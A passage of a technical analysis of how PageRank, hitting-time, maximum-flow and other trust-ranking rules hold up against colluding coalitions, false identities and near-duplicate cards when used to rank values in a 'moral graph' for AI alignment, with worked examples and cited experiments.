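If $\sigma$ is 0.15, a spammer who pays 3% of the total price gets at most 20% of the total score.

Any rule that ignores which pages are trusted has zero spam resistance, by much the same copying argument as in the theorem on symmetric rules. Spammers can gain nothing under a rule that gives a score only to trusted pages, but such a rule leaves almost all pages unranked.

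Personalised PageRank with restart probability $\varepsilon$ and a trusted seed is $\varepsilon$-spam-resistant on every graph. The seed does not remove the gain a link farm gets from cycles, so a spammer can still multiply the score they paid for by up to $1/\varepsilon$, or about 6.7 at the usual restart probability of 15%. This bound is close to the best possible because a spammer can get almost this much on a graph where every page links to every other.

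The proof sets each page's price to its personalised PageRank score, rescaled so that the prices add up to 1. A ranker who wants the guarantee therefore has to watch pages in proportion to their scores.

### Taking the minimum over several seeds

A single seed distorts the ranking because the walker spends at least 15% of its time there. If 1,000 pages should each score 0.001, the seed would score at least 150 times what it should. Pages near the seed would also gain.

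Farach-Colton and colleagues measure this against a reference score, the share of time a walker would spend at each page if it never restarted. The distortion at a page is the factor by which the rule's score is above or below the reference score, ignoring differences between scores that are both negligible. The distortion of the ranking is the largest distortion at any page.

Farach-Colton and colleagues propose a remedy called Min-PPR, which computes personalised PageRank separately from several trusted seeds, gives each page the lowest of its scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1. They explain that if two seeds are far apart, a walk from one gives a reasonable score to the other and its neighbours, so taking the minimum removes the spike in scores around each seed. They state that Google used this version of PageRank, citing a personal communication from an early employee.

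With $k$ seeds, Min-PPR is $\varepsilon/3k$-spam-resistant, so its guarantee is nine times weaker with three seeds than with one. In return, if the ranker draws the seeds at random according to some PageRank, distortion on a graph of $n$ nodes is at most 2 with probability at least $1 - n/4^k$. For 85 nodes, six seeds would make that lower bound about 98%.

Both results require a short mixing time, which is the number of steps after which a walker's position hardly depends on where it started. It must be at most $1/(210\,\varepsilon\,\delta \log_2 n)$ for the distortion result, where $\delta$ is at least 1 and sets which scores count as negligible, and at most $1/(3\varepsilon(3 + \log_2 n))$ for spam resistance. On a graph of $n = 85$ nodes with the usual restart probability of $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the limits are about 0.005 steps for distortion and 0.24 for spam resistance, which no such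 graph can meet. Lowering the restart probability to 0.01 would raise the spam-resistance limit to about 3.5 steps, but the distortion limit would still be less than one.

### What happened on a real web graph

Farach-Colton and colleagues also tested several rules on a crawl of 114,529 British websites. Volunteers had labelled 344 of the sites as spam and 5,709 as normal. The researchers treated the normal sites as trusted and drew between 1 and 30 seeds from them at random, repeating the draw 50 times for each number of seeds. The table shows their averages for 15% restarts.

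| Rule | Total score of labelled spam sites | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PageRank | 0.0021 | 31,059 |
| Mean over the seeds | 0.0004 | 9,482 |
| Median over the seeds | 0.0006 | 1,051 |
| Minimum over the seeds | 0.0008 | 274 |

Two or three seeds brought most of the benefit. The total score of honest sites did not fall, and under the minimum and the median it was 16–18% higher than under ordinary PageRank.

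These are large improvements, though a distortion of 274 is still far above 2. The experiment tried restart probabilities as low as 0.1%, but none was low enough for the distortion theorem to apply to this graph. The spammers in the crawl had also built their links without knowing which pages would be seeds. A spammer who knew the seeds, as the model assumes, could target the pages next to them.

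The median let through slightly less spam than the minimum but depended more on the choice of seeds. When the researchers used three known spam sites as seeds instead of three trusted ones, the total score of spam rose by 28% under the minimum and 105% under the median. They suggest this is because the minimum of several PageRanks is always equivalent to a single PageRank with the same restart probability, while the median may be equivalent only to one with a much higher restart probability. In one of their tests, the median behaved as if the walker restarted 47% of the time and so followed few links before each restart.

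### Which guarantees carry over to a moral graph

The result for a single seed doesn't require the random walk to mix, so a sparse graph of values doesn't invalidate it. The results for Min-PPR do not carry over, because on a graph without cycles, a walker that never restarts ends up at a sink. If there are several sinks, its starting point affects which one it reaches, so there is no single reference score to measure distortion against.

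Declaring a card a trusted seed also does not protect the edges leaving it. A coalition can vote on those edges as on any others, whereas a spammer cannot change the links on a trusted web page.

The organiser could partly restore the model's assumption by freezing the edges out of each seed after a verified group has voted on them. Other values would remain exposed, and a seed's neighbours matter most when the seed has few edges. Farach-Colton and colleagues note that such neighbours are very profitable for a spammer to acquire, even if they would otherwise rank low, and need a high price. In a graph as sparse as the 2023 graph, most seeds would have few edges.

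### A small example with one seed

Suppose a context has seven values and seven accepted edges. The seed S has edges to A and B, and U has edges to B and C. A, B and C each have an edge to W, which is a sink. The coalition's target, T, has no edges.

A walk starts at S, follows an outgoing edge with probability 0.85 at each step, and ends when it restarts or reaches a sink. A value's score is the chance that the walk reaches it. Rescaling these scores to add up to 1 gives personalised PageRank for a walker that returns to the seed from every sink. A and B each score 0.425. W scores 85% of their combined total, or 0.7225, and U, C and T score 0.

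S scores 1, and no other value can score more than 0.85 because the walk must continue for at least one step to reach it. On a moral graph without cycles, a single seed would therefore always win, so the organiser has to exclude it to avoid choosing the winner in advance.

With S excluded, W wins. The coalition cannot help T by creating any number of boosters. Capturing the leader's outgoing edge is no longer enough, even against a weak leader, because an edge from W gives T only 85% of W's score, or 0.614, and T has no restart score to make up the difference.

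If voters accept a second false edge, from A to T, the attack still succeeds because W falls to 0.542 and T rises to 0.641. The seed stops the attack that needed 23 accepted edges in the earlier example, but not the one that needed two. The coalition can also still block W by voting down the edge from A to W, which drops W to 0.361, behind A and B.

### The same example with two seeds

If U is added as a second seed, the walk from U gives B and C 0.425 each and W 0.7225. Each value then keeps the lower of its scores from the two walks, so W gets 0.7225 and B gets 0.425. The others get zero, including both seeds, because neither seed can be reached from the other. W wins, and the organiser no longer needs a special rule to exclude the seeds.

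| Attack | W, one seed | T, one seed | W, two seeds | T, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or boosters only | 0.723 | 0 | 0.723 | 0 |
| False edge from S to T | 0.482 | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0 |
| False edge from W to T | 0.723 | 0.614 | 0.723 | 0.614 |
| False edges from W and A to T | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.542 | 0.614 |
| Honest edge from A to W blocked | 0.361 | 0 | 0.361 | 0 |

The second seed makes the false edge from S useless, because the walk from U never reaches T. It offers no such protection against an edge from W, which lies downstream of both seeds. With false edges from W and A, T still wins. Blocking the edge from A to W still costs W first place, this time to B. (Rescaling each seed's scores to add up to 1 before taking the minimum changes none of these results.)

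Under the minimum, a coalition has to succeed from every seed to raise T, but from only one to lower W. For example, the false edge from A to T diverts score only in the walk from S, yet W loses the lead. If the coalition cuts every path from S to W by blocking the edges from A and B, W's score falls to zero, however high it is in the walk from U. Where a seed has only one path to the leader, blocking a single edge has the same effect, and each added seed gives the coalition another chance to do this. On a moral graph, where people can vote edges down, the median score from three or more seeds may therefore be safer than the minimum, since the coalition would have to cut off W from most of them.

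A coalition could also create the equivalent of a honey pot by submitting an appealing value and letting honest voters connect it to the seeds. The coalition's members would probably see the stories about improving on that value, and could use their votes to create an edge from it to T.

The pricing result suggests a practical defence, which is to divide extra checks on outgoing edges in proportion to each value's score. In the one-seed example, A, B and W hold 27%, 27% and 46% of the score outside the seed, so an organiser with 100 extra verified votes to spend on these checks would put 27 into A, 27 into B and 46 into W. The most valuable edges would then be the hardest to capture, but someone who has honestly found a value wiser than W would also need more support than someone who has improved on an obscure one.

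### What would a trusted value be?

Trusting a web page means trusting its owner to link honestly. A value has no owner, so using it as a trusted seed means trusting the votes on its outgoing edges, which is different from judging the value to be wise.

Seeding the wisest value would defeat the purpose of the ranking. If W is the only seed, the walker never leaves it and W gets the entire score, just as under the rule that ranks only trusted pages. A useful seed is an ordinary value that many people hold, with several well-tested edges leading to wiser ones. In the parenting scenario, "Inspiring Discipline" would be a better seed than "Igniting Curiosity", even though participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser.

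The graph would need many such seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues could use fewer than 200 seeds for 31 million sites because links connect much of the web. The institute had planned 100 scenarios for its next graph. If no edges connected those scenarios, two seeds for each would already come to 200. Some seeds might serve several scenarios, since trial participants endorsed cards from their own and other scenarios at the same rate, about 38%. Choosing seeds would still be a large editorial task.

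### Who could name the seeds?

The organiser could choose the trusted starting values most easily. Kamvar and colleagues reason that designers and early users have little motive to destroy a network they built. But the organiser of a moral graph might favour particular values without wanting to destroy the graph, and it already controls the model that proposes the comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues note that AI companies are uneasy about setting alignment targets themselves, and letting them choose the starting values would return part of that role to them.

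A citizens' panel drawn by lot would be harder to pack. A coalition making up 10% of the population would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a majority on a random panel of 25, and a coalition making up 30% would have about a 2% chance. The organiser would have to check only 25 identities, and the panel could spend days on the task. After the draw, though, a lobbyist would have to persuade or bribe only 13 people.

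An earlier round with verified participants could supply the seeds without a panel. The organiser could let the walker restart at each value in proportion to the number of verified people who had articulated it, giving each person equal weight. This fits the institute's argument about Alice, Betty and Carla, in which support flows onwards from the value a person holds. Using the earlier round's winners as seeds would be a mistake, because they are mostly sinks, and only values judged wiser than those winners could score in the next round.

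It also lets a value's popularity affect its score again. With 500 honest participants spread evenly over 85 values, a leading value with 20 times the restart share of an average value would have a score worth about 118 people. A group of 118 colluders who all submitted the same card could match it without winning a vote on any edge. That group is far larger than the 16 people who could vote in two false edges, but its influence would come from headcount, which Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid.

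### Do seeds bring back an elite?

Klingefjord and colleagues object to methods that select experts in advance, give more weight to people with credentials, or brief participants with material from chosen experts. They argue that such methods narrow participation undemocratically and keep new expertise from being recognised. Seeds are open to a similar objection, because a value that no seed can reach scores zero whatever its merits. In the abortion scenario, an organiser who seeded only "Informed Autonomy" would exclude "Faith-anchored personal growth" without anyone voting against it, unless a chain of accepted edges led to it.

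Using a seed also has a philosophical drawback. The paper defines a gain in wisdom as a local step from one value to another, which needs no ultimate principle to justify it. A seed doesn't supply such a principle, but it privileges some starting points over others, and participants can't contest that by voting on edges.

The organiser can answer part of the objection by choosing several seeds, publishing them and leaving them open to revision. A public list lets outsiders see what the organiser assumed. EigenTrust instead allows the pre-trusted participants to stay anonymous, which makes them harder to target. A moral graph with secret seeds couldn't be fully audited, so its organiser has to assume that a coalition knows every seed and protect the edges around the seeds.

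Multiple seeds could come from opposing camps, such as one value common among Republicans and another common among Democrats. Taking the minimum score across seeds then favours values that both seeds lead to, like those the institute found in its trial. If the two camps share no wiser value, every score is zero. Min-PPR then keeps the largest group of seeds that do lead to a common value and drops the rest, choosing arbitrarily if there is a tie. With two seeds, this would discard one camp without any notice. An organiser would do better to declare that the context has no winner.

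Revising the starting values lets excluded groups add their own, but this works only if the starting values are chosen separately from the ranking. If each round's results determine the next round's starting values, a coalition that succeeds once can carry its advantage forward.

How much the choice of seeds matters depends on the graph. In the web experiment, replacing three trusted seeds with three spam sites lowered the total score of trusted sites under the minimum by only about 3%. The web is so well connected that a walker's starting point has little effect on where it ends up, so people who disagree about the seeds would still get similar rankings. On a sparse moral graph, different seeds can produce different winners. An organiser could recompute the ranking under every seed list that a participating group proposes and publish all the results. If the same value wins under every list,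 the dispute over seeds doesn't affect the outcome in that context. Otherwise, having more people vote on the connecting edges might settle the question better than arguing about who should choose the seeds.

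## Do hitting time and flow rules resist collusion better than PageRank?

Hitting-time rules count only the walker's first arrival at a node, so nobody gains by making the walker return. Flow rules cap how much trust can pass along each edge. Both stop some well-known attacks on web rankings. On a moral graph, though, hitting time gives the same ranking as PageRank unless the graph has cycles. Flow rules help only if each edge's capacity reflects the votes behind it.

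### First arrivals and return visits

A PageRank walk is a series of explorations, each starting at a random node and ending when the walker restarts. Hopcroft and Sheldon score a node $v$ by the share of explorations that reach it, $h(v)$. They call the rule "hitting time" because $h(v)$ also determines the average number of steps the walker takes to first reach $v$.

The earlier formula that separated restart gain from cycle gain, for a graph without sinks, can be written in terms of $h(v)$:

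$$PR(v) = (1-a)\,\frac{h(v)}{1-\rho(v)}$$

Here $a$ is the follow probability and $\rho(v)$ is the chance that a walker leaving $v$ returns to it before restarting. A page's own links affect only $\rho(v)$. Hitting time does not depend on $\rho(v)$, so a page's owner cannot change its hitting time score by changing its links.

The owner can still lower a rival's score by removing links, but only by the share of explorations that reached the rival through the owner's page. Hopcroft and Sheldon deduce that a page cannot use this method to overtake another with at least twice its score. At the usual settings, it can catch up with at most 13 of the pages whose scores are at least 50% higher than its own.

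Hitting time gives less protection against false identities, because new pages still receive restarts. If an owner's new pages receive a share $\sigma$ of all restarts, the owner's score can rise from $h$ to as much as $(1-\sigma)h + \sigma$. For example, if the new pages receive a tenth of the restarts, a score of 0.01 could rise to 0.109.

### What changes on a moral graph

On a graph without cycles, the walker never returns to a value before it restarts. If it also jumps from sinks to random nodes, PageRank equals $h(v)$ times the same constant for every value, so the two rules produce the same order. In the earlier example with the leading value W and the coalition's target T, either the 23 boosters or the two false edges from W and A still put T first.

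Hitting time does make the treatment of sinks irrelevant. In the four-value example, where C points to D, PageRank gives D 0.824 and C 0.101 if the walker stays at a sink until it restarts. Hitting time gives D 0.824 and C 0.675 whether or not the walker stays there. An organiser who uses hitting time has one fewer arbitrary choice to make.

Hitting time would also let the organiser keep cycles in the graph, so a false edge that closes a cycle would no longer cause honest edges to be removed. In the earlier example, a false edge from W to P closed a cycle through A and made W lose the lead. If the organiser keeps all three edges and uses hitting time, W stays first with 20 units, whereas under PageRank it would rise to about 52. P rises to 18.9 and A to 18.8.

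Hopcroft and Sheldon's guarantees assume that each owner controls only their own page's links, but a coalition can vote on the edges leaving a rival value such as W. By their theorem, changing the edges that leave W can add at most W's score to another value's score. That limit still allows a large gain when W has 20 units and a single false edge gives T 17 of them.

### Limiting the flow into a false region

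A maximum flow rule gives every edge a capacity and scores a node by the largest amount that can flow to it from a trusted seed without exceeding any edge's capacity. The flow into a group of nodes cannot exceed the total capacity of the edges that enter the group from outside. Attackers can therefore add any number of nodes and links inside the group without raising any member's score above that total.

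The wisdom edges of a moral graph have no capacities, so the organiser would have to define the capacities. If every accepted edge had a capacity of 1, an edge that won by one vote could carry as much flow as a unanimous one. A better capacity would be the margin, which is the number of votes for the edge minus the number against.

Suppose the seed S has edges to A and B, which both have edges to W. Fifteen honest voters support each edge and nobody opposes it, so each edge has a capacity of 15. A and B can each receive 15 units of flow, and W can receive 30. Fifteen honest voters oppose any edge to the coalition's target T, and each colluder can vote on three stories.

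| What the coalition does | A and B | W | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 16 people vote in an edge from W to T | 15 | 30 | 1 |
| The same 16 also vote in an edge from A to T | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| 8 people vote against the edges from A and B to W | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| 23 people vote in edges from A and B to T and block the edge from A to W | 15 | 15 | 16 |

The two false edges that defeated seeded PageRank now give T only 2 units. If T had fifty boosters, all linked to one another, its score would still be 2.

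Flow does much less to stop a coalition that only wants to lower W's rank. Eight people can put W below A and B by reducing the margins of two honest edges, though they could not have blocked either edge under a simple majority rule. A coalition of 23 can also still put T first by both creating false edges and blocking an edge. That is not many more than the 16 people who could defeat seeded PageRank.

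Maximum flow also allows many false identities to benefit from the same edge. Stannat and colleagues note that no single false identity can outscore the attacker, but each can match the attacker's score, so their combined score has no limit. This doesn't affect a moral graph if the developer uses only the top value. But if the developer trains a model on the whole ranking, a coalition could fill the places below the winner with variants of its own value.

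### Protecting the score and protecting the rank

Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, but they also gave conditions under which a rule that starts from a seed is Sybil-proof. In such a rule, each path from the seed delivers some trust to the node at its end, and the rule combines the amounts from different paths. Extending a path must never increase what it delivers, extra trust must never lower a score, and splitting one path into several must not raise the total. If a rule meets these conditions, an attacker can't raise their score with false identities. If it also counts only the best path to each node instead of adding the paths together, false identities can't improve the attacker's rank either.

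Maximum flow adds up the flow along different paths, so it protects a node's score from manipulation but not always its rank. Suppose a seed has edges of capacity 2 to U and capacity 1 to V, and U has an edge of capacity 2 to V. V can receive 3 units of flow and U can receive 2. If U's owner removes the link to V, V falls to 1 and U overtakes it. Stannat and colleagues call maximum flow rank-Sybil-proof, but the attackers in their model only add edges.

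A shortest path rule ranks nodes by how few steps they are from the seed. An attacker cannot lower the rank of a node that is closer to the seed than they are, even by cutting their own links, because the shortest path to that node doesn't pass through them.

| Rule | Can an owner raise their own score? | Can an owner gain rank? |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Yes | Yes |
| Hitting time with random restarts | Only with false identities | Yes |
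| Personalised PageRank | Yes, by creating a loop | Yes |
| Personalised hitting time | No | Yes, by cutting links a rival depends on |
| Maximum flow from a seed | No | Yes, by cutting links a rival depends on |
| Shortest path from a seed | No | No |

The safest rule in the table is unsuited to finding the wisest value. With a seed at S, a shortest path rule ranks A and B above W because they are closer, even though participants judged W wiser than both. Under any rule that counts only the best path and meets Cheng and Friedman's conditions, W can at most tie with the higher-ranked of A and B, because its best path runs through one of them and extending a path cannot raise the score it gives. A moral graph needs a rule that can rank a value above the ones it improves on, and that requires adding up support from several paths.

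### Testing hitting time with a personal starting point

In *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016) start every walk at the participant who wants the ranking instead of at a random node. New identities then receive no restarts, so they cannot add to the attacker's score. Liu and colleagues prove that the best attack on personalised hitting time is to drop all reports about other participants and create no false identities. The best attack on ordinary hitting time uses as many false identities as possible.

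They simulated a market of 500 participants who each rated 50 others after trading with them. Trustworthy participants were more likely to choose trustworthy partners and so had better information to report. In one test, they measured how many places an attacker could gain, averaged over five attackers with different starting ranks. Under personalised PageRank, a loop with a single false identity gained the attacker about 70 places. Under personalised hitting time, attackers gained almost no places even with 50 false identities. Both rules did worse with random restarts than in their personalised versions.

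Another test, with 100 participants, measured how useful the rankings were to honest participants. Each one traded with the highest-ranked of a few random candidates, and the researchers counted how many trades succeeded. With ten false identities per attacker, personalised hitting time gave the best results once attackers exceeded 4% of participants in a sparse network or 10% in a dense one. With very few attackers, PageRank and ordinary hitting time did slightly better in sparse networks, and a plain average of everyone's ratings did best in dense ones.

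Liu and colleagues left out maximum flow and shortest paths because earlier work had found them less informative than PageRank and hitting time when everybody is honest. Tang, Seuken and Parkes (2010) describe existing trust rules as very robust to manipulation or very informative, but never both. They show that combining rules can produce hybrids that fall between these extremes.

The number of operations needed to calculate personalised hitting time exactly for every pair of participants grows with the fourth power of the network's size. In Liu and colleagues' tests, simulating random walks was faster for networks of about 100 participants or more. The number of operations hardly matters for a moral graph of 85 values, because 85 to the fourth power is only about 52 million.

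The simulated attackers could change only their own reports, and honest participants never vouched for a false identity. Neither assumption holds on a moral graph, where honest voters may support an edge to a card the colluders wrote. On a graph without cycles, personalised hitting time produces the same ranking as seeded PageRank, so it would fail against the same two false edges.

### Tolerating some false identities

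In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) allow false identities some gain but aim to keep the total within a fixed multiple of what the attacker earned honestly, however many identities the attacker adds. They designed MeritRank for online organisations that distribute rewards according to members' ratings of one another, where the combined score of all the attacker's identities determines the payout.

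Personalised hitting time lets an attacker collect score through a long chain of false identities, each vouching for the next. If the walker follows an edge with probability $a$ at each step, the chain's total is at most $a/(1-a)$ times the attacker's own score. This limit is 5.67 times at the usual setting of $a = 0.85$ and 1.5 times at $a = 0.6$. MeritRank lowers the limit by ending the walk more often, which Nasrulin and colleagues call transitivity decay.

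MeritRank also reduces a node's score if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through the same intermediate node, because false regions often connect to the honest network at a single point. The organiser sets the threshold for "nearly all" and the size of the penalty. Another option reduces the weight of old feedback.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these measures on forum activity from MakerDAO, an organisation run by holders of a cryptocurrency. Almost three years of data gave a graph of 2,057 users and 35,853 edges. They chose an attacker from the ten most reputable users and repeated the attack every week after the first 20 weeks. Ending walks more often limited the attacker's gain, and the penalty for a single connection reduced it further while changing the scores less. Reducing the weight of old feedback increased the attacker's gain, because the attacker could add new identities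 every week.

To measure the downside of the defences, the researchers compared each user's score with the score the same rule would give without the defences. This shows how much the scores changed, but not whether they became less accurate.

The penalty for a single connection would catch the simplest capture of a leader on a moral graph, because every walk to T would pass through W. It would be harder to tune against the attack with two false edges, because W would then depend on one node almost as much as T does. In the earlier one-seed example, T scores 0.641 and W scores 0.542 under that attack. About 72% of the walks that reach T pass through W, and 67% of those that reach W pass through B.

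| Share of walks that triggers the penalty | T | W | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.641 | 0.542 | T |
| 70% | 0.321 | 0.542 | W |
| 65% | 0.321 | 0.271 | A and B, with 0.425 each |

The organiser would have to set the threshold between 67% and 72% to keep W first. The penalty would also hurt honest discoveries. When participants first recognise a value as wiser than W, it usually has just one incoming edge, from W, so it looks the same as the coalition's target. On a graph as sparse as the 2023 graph, many honest values would probably depend on a single edge.

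These rules are still used as alternatives to each other. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft specification for scoring trust from records of pairwise interactions, lets implementers choose between maximum flow and MeritRank.

### Following chains less far

An organiser can also keep PageRank and lower the follow probability $a$, so the walker restarts more often. Each value then depends more on its direct supporters and less on values further back, which makes it harder to capture a leader's outgoing edge. A leader can lose to a single false edge when its score is below $1/(1-a)$. This threshold falls from 6.67 units at $a = 0.85$ to 2 units at $a = 0.5$.

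The four-value graph, with edges from A and B to C and from C to D, shows what the organiser gives up. The last two rows show separate attacks, one using a false edge from D to T and the other using three boosters that point to T. The final column counts incoming edges and ignores chains.

| Value | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2.70 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
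| D | 3.30 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T, with a false edge from D | 3.80 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T, with three boosters | 3.55 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |

At a follow probability of 0.85, the false edge from D puts T first. Lowering it to 0.5 leaves T tied with C and D, but also removes D's lead over C, although participants judged D wiser. In this graph, D beats C only when the follow probability is above 0.5. At 0, the edges have no effect and every value has the same score. Just above 0, the order is the same as in the last column, with C ahead of D.

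MeritRank's main experiments used a follow probability of 0.6. At that setting, D would still beat C, by 2.32 to 2.2, but one false edge from D would still put T first with 2.39.

Lowering the follow probability doesn't protect against boosters. Three boosters put T first at both 0.85 and 0.5, and also when values are ranked by their number of incoming edges. A lower probability also makes boosters more effective against values that rely on long chains. At 0.5, a target needs only two boosters to guarantee that it beats a value at the end of a single chain, compared with seven at 0.85. The honest judgements early in a long chain count for almost nothing at 0.5, since one ten steps back adds about 0.001 units instead of 0.2.

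The simplest rule would ignore the edges and count participants' direct votes for cards. If each verified person can cast one vote for a card, 16 colluders can add only 16 votes to it, and they cannot redirect support that others gave to a rival. But this rule would pick the most popular card and discard the chains of judgement that PageRank was chosen to capture, including those that lifted "Informed Autonomy" in the trial.

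## Can near-duplicate values be used to gain rank?

A coalition can manipulate PageRank in two ways by using slightly different versions of one value. It can add reworded copies of a lesser value to boost another value's score, because each card that stays separate adds its own base share. It can also add a reworded copy of the leading value to divide the score that flows into the leader.

Honest voters may supply the votes for both attacks. In the earlier example, the leader W has 20 units and its supporters A and B have 11.18 each. Suppose the coalition submits W′, a rewording of W. Voters can honestly accept edges to it from A and B, since anyone who finds W wiser than A should think the same of W′. Each supporter then splits its outgoing score between W and W′, so they get 10.5 units each and fall behind A and B. Similarly, if voters already consider the target T wiser than some common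 value, they will probably accept edges to T from rewordings of that value, and 23 such boosters would put T above W.

### How the trial merged cards

Deduplication is the main obstacle to these attacks. In the 2023 trial, a language model compared each new card in turn with the most similar ones already in the pool. Klingefjord and colleagues allowed two cards to merge only if they met four criteria:

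1. Someone told to follow one card's list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other's.
2. A person who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
3. The cards had roughly the same level of detail.
4. The people who articulated the cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

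The system generated stories and collected edge votes only for the cards that remained after merging. About 485 of the 500 participants got a card, but only 85 values remained. If each of those participants submitted one card, roughly 400 cards must have merged into older ones.

The number of nodes can depend on the order in which cards arrive. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) points out that similarity is not transitive, so X may resemble Y and Y may resemble Z without X resembling Z. If Y arrives first, X and Z both merge into it and the graph gets one node, but if X and Z arrive first, it gets two. A coalition that wants many nodes would therefore submit its most dissimilar versions first.

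### What the 95% figure measures

Klingefjord and colleagues think further adjustments, such as using participants' approvals to tune the embeddings, could raise the share of participants who feel well represented by their merged card from 95% to 99%.

The 95% figure is good evidence that merging seldom misrepresented honest participants. It doesn't measure how often the system failed to merge duplicates, because the question covered only merged cards. A coalition would rely on the system failing to merge its cards, and nobody appears to have tested this with deliberate near-duplicates.

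Participants may also have been easy to satisfy. An organiser could check by showing some of them a similar card that the model had not merged with theirs. If most felt equally well represented, either participants accept almost any similar card or the model leaves too many duplicates unmerged.

### Merging too little and merging too much

A coalition can keep two cards separate by making them fail just one of the four criteria. The level of detail is probably the easiest to change. The card "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when a person's eyes light up with interest. A version that lists a child's questions about stars, dinosaurs and engines is more specific, though a parent might act on both cards similarly. Since the institute published its code, attackers could probably run the same check on their drafts and submit only the versions that stay separate.

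A looser check would catch more of these copies, but it would also erase real distinctions. A wiser value often clarifies what a lesser one was about, so two cards joined by a wisdom edge are likely to be similar. Merging them deletes the edge. If the system merged "Inspiring Discipline" with "Igniting Curiosity", the graph would lose the judgement that curiosity works better when motivation is the issue. Merging can also create cycles. If the graph has edges from X to A and from A to Y, merging X with Y turns them into a loop, and the rule for cycles then removes both edges.

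Colluders can also try to get their card merged into a popular value. In the trial, this gained them little because the older card kept its wording. A system that acted on the fourth criterion by updating both lists would be riskier, because a colluder could add an item to a card that many other people had articulated.

### Testing PageRank for independence of clones

Voting theorists have studied duplicate candidates since at least 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman introduced a criterion called independence of clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of the two never changes which other candidates win, and the remaining clone wins exactly when at least one of the two won before the removal.

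Plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, fails the independence of clones criterion because clones split their supporters' votes. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), candidate *a* beats *b* by 62 votes to 38. When a clone of *a* enters, the 62 votes split 34 to 28 and *b* wins. Clones help under the Borda count because it awards a candidate points for each rival ranked below it. If at least one voter prefers *b* to *a*, *b* can always win by adding enough clones ranked just below it. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, is one of the few well-known rules that meet the criterion.

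Participants in a moral graph don't rank all the values, so the definition of clones has to change slightly. Here, two cards are clones if they have the same edges to and from every other card and no edge between them. The simplest test is a chain of three values, with an edge from A to B and another from B to C. The table shows each card's PageRank, in units of the base share, for the original graph and then with one card cloned.

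| Card | Original | A cloned | B cloned | C cloned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.85 | 2.70 | 1.43 each | 1.85 |
| C | 2.57 | 3.30 | 3.42 | 1.79 each |
| Winner | C | C | C | B |

PageRank fails the test. C wins in the original graph, but adding a clone of C makes B the winner, even though the graph marks both versions of C as wiser than B. As in plurality voting, clones of a winner split its score. PageRank also has a weakness like that of the Borda count, because clones of A or B raise C's score.

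Removing the base share would not prevent the split. *PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution* (Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies a version in which the follow probability approaches 1, so restarts have almost no effect. In a cycle of three alternatives, all three tie for first. If one is replaced by two copies, each copy gets half the original's score, and neither ties for first any longer.

### When the copies are not exact

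Attackers will submit near-clones, and Delemazure proves that no reasonable voting rule is fully independent of them. Independence requires that if one of two near-clones wins and then withdraws, the other wins. Suppose 50 voters rank three candidates a, b, c, another 50 rank them c, b, a, and one voter ranks them a, c, b. All 101 voters place b next to c, and all but one place a next to b. If a wins and withdraws, b should win, but c beats b by 51 to 50. If b wins and withdraws, c should win, but a beats c by 51 to 50. If c wins and withdraws, b should win, but a beats b by 51 to 50. Any rule that follows the majority when two candidates remain therefore violates the criterion, whichever candidate wins. With more voters, the near-clones can be made arbitrarily close to exact clones, so no similarity threshold avoids the problem.

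In practice, some rules still do better than others. Delemazure examined 2,581 groups of five people who had each ranked four statements that a language model wrote from the group's opinions. For pairs of statements where exactly one of the five people ranked another statement between the two, instant-runoff voting met the criterion 85% of the time and plurality 73%. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the groups, compared with 17.3% when the rankings were random. A language model also writes the values cards, so a moral graph may contain many near-duplicates even if nobody is attacking it.

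### Giving similar cards less weight

Near-duplicates also distort the training of AI models on human preferences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard way of fitting reward scores to people's choices between pairs of answers is not robust to near-duplicates. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest reward to romance at first, but to art after the researchers added near-duplicates.

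Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-duplicates split the same region between them, so they also split its weight. With these weights, adding the near-duplicates left the rewards in the Paris test roughly unchanged.

On a moral graph, an organiser could let the walker restart at each card in proportion to such a weight, but a near-copy can take most of the original's weight. In a worked example by Procaccia and colleagues, three answers at corners of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added at a distance of 0.1, the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. This does little harm in their setting, because the original and the copy end up with similar rewards. In a moral graph the two can have different outgoing edges,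 so a coalition could copy an honest card, take nearly all of its restart share and pass it to T. The proof also assumes that the data reflect the population's true preferences, which would not hold if colluders supplied many of the votes.

Berriaud and colleagues avoid the unequal split by requiring near-copies to get nearly equal weights. Their method connects all items within some distance of each other and groups those with identical sets of neighbours. Every group gets the same total weight, divided equally among its members. The method repeats this for every distance from zero up to a chosen limit and averages the weights, so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold for what counts as a duplicate.

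Suppose a graph has 85 honest cards, all farther apart than the limit, and a coalition adds 23 boosters that are a tenth of the limit from one another. The boosters count as 23 groups for the smallest tenth of distances and as one group for the rest. Their combined share of restarts falls from 21% to 3.2%, or about as much as 2.8 honest cards receive. Adding more boosters at the same spacing can't raise the share above about 11%.

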